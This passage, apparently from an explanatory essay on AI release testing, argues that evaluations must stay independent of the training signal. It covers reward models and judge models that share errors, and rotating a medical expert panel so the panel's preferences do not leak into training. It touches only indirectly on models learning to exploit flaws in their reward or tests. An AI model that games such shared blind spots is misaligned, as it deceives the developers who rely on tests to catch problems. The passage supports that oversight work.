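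Developers publish little about how they weigh conflicting evidence. OpenAI's promises after the GPT-4o episode did not specify how much testers' impressions would count against good measurements. The company warned that its tests would never catch everything and that live use would keep revealing subtle problems of tone and style.

A release test with a different name from the training signal is not necessarily independent of it. Two reward models trained on the same preference pairs will probably share many errors, and a judge model may give high scores to the same kinds of answers as the model that supplied the training scores. For the hypothetical assistant, the experts who compare medical answers should be different people from those who labelled its training data, and they should work on prompts that the training team has never seen.

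This separation weakens over time if the developer changes the reward whenever the expert panel rejects a candidate, because the panel's preferences and blind spots gradually become part of the training. After several rounds, the developer should replace some of the panel's members and move the old panel's labels into the training data, where they can still be useful.
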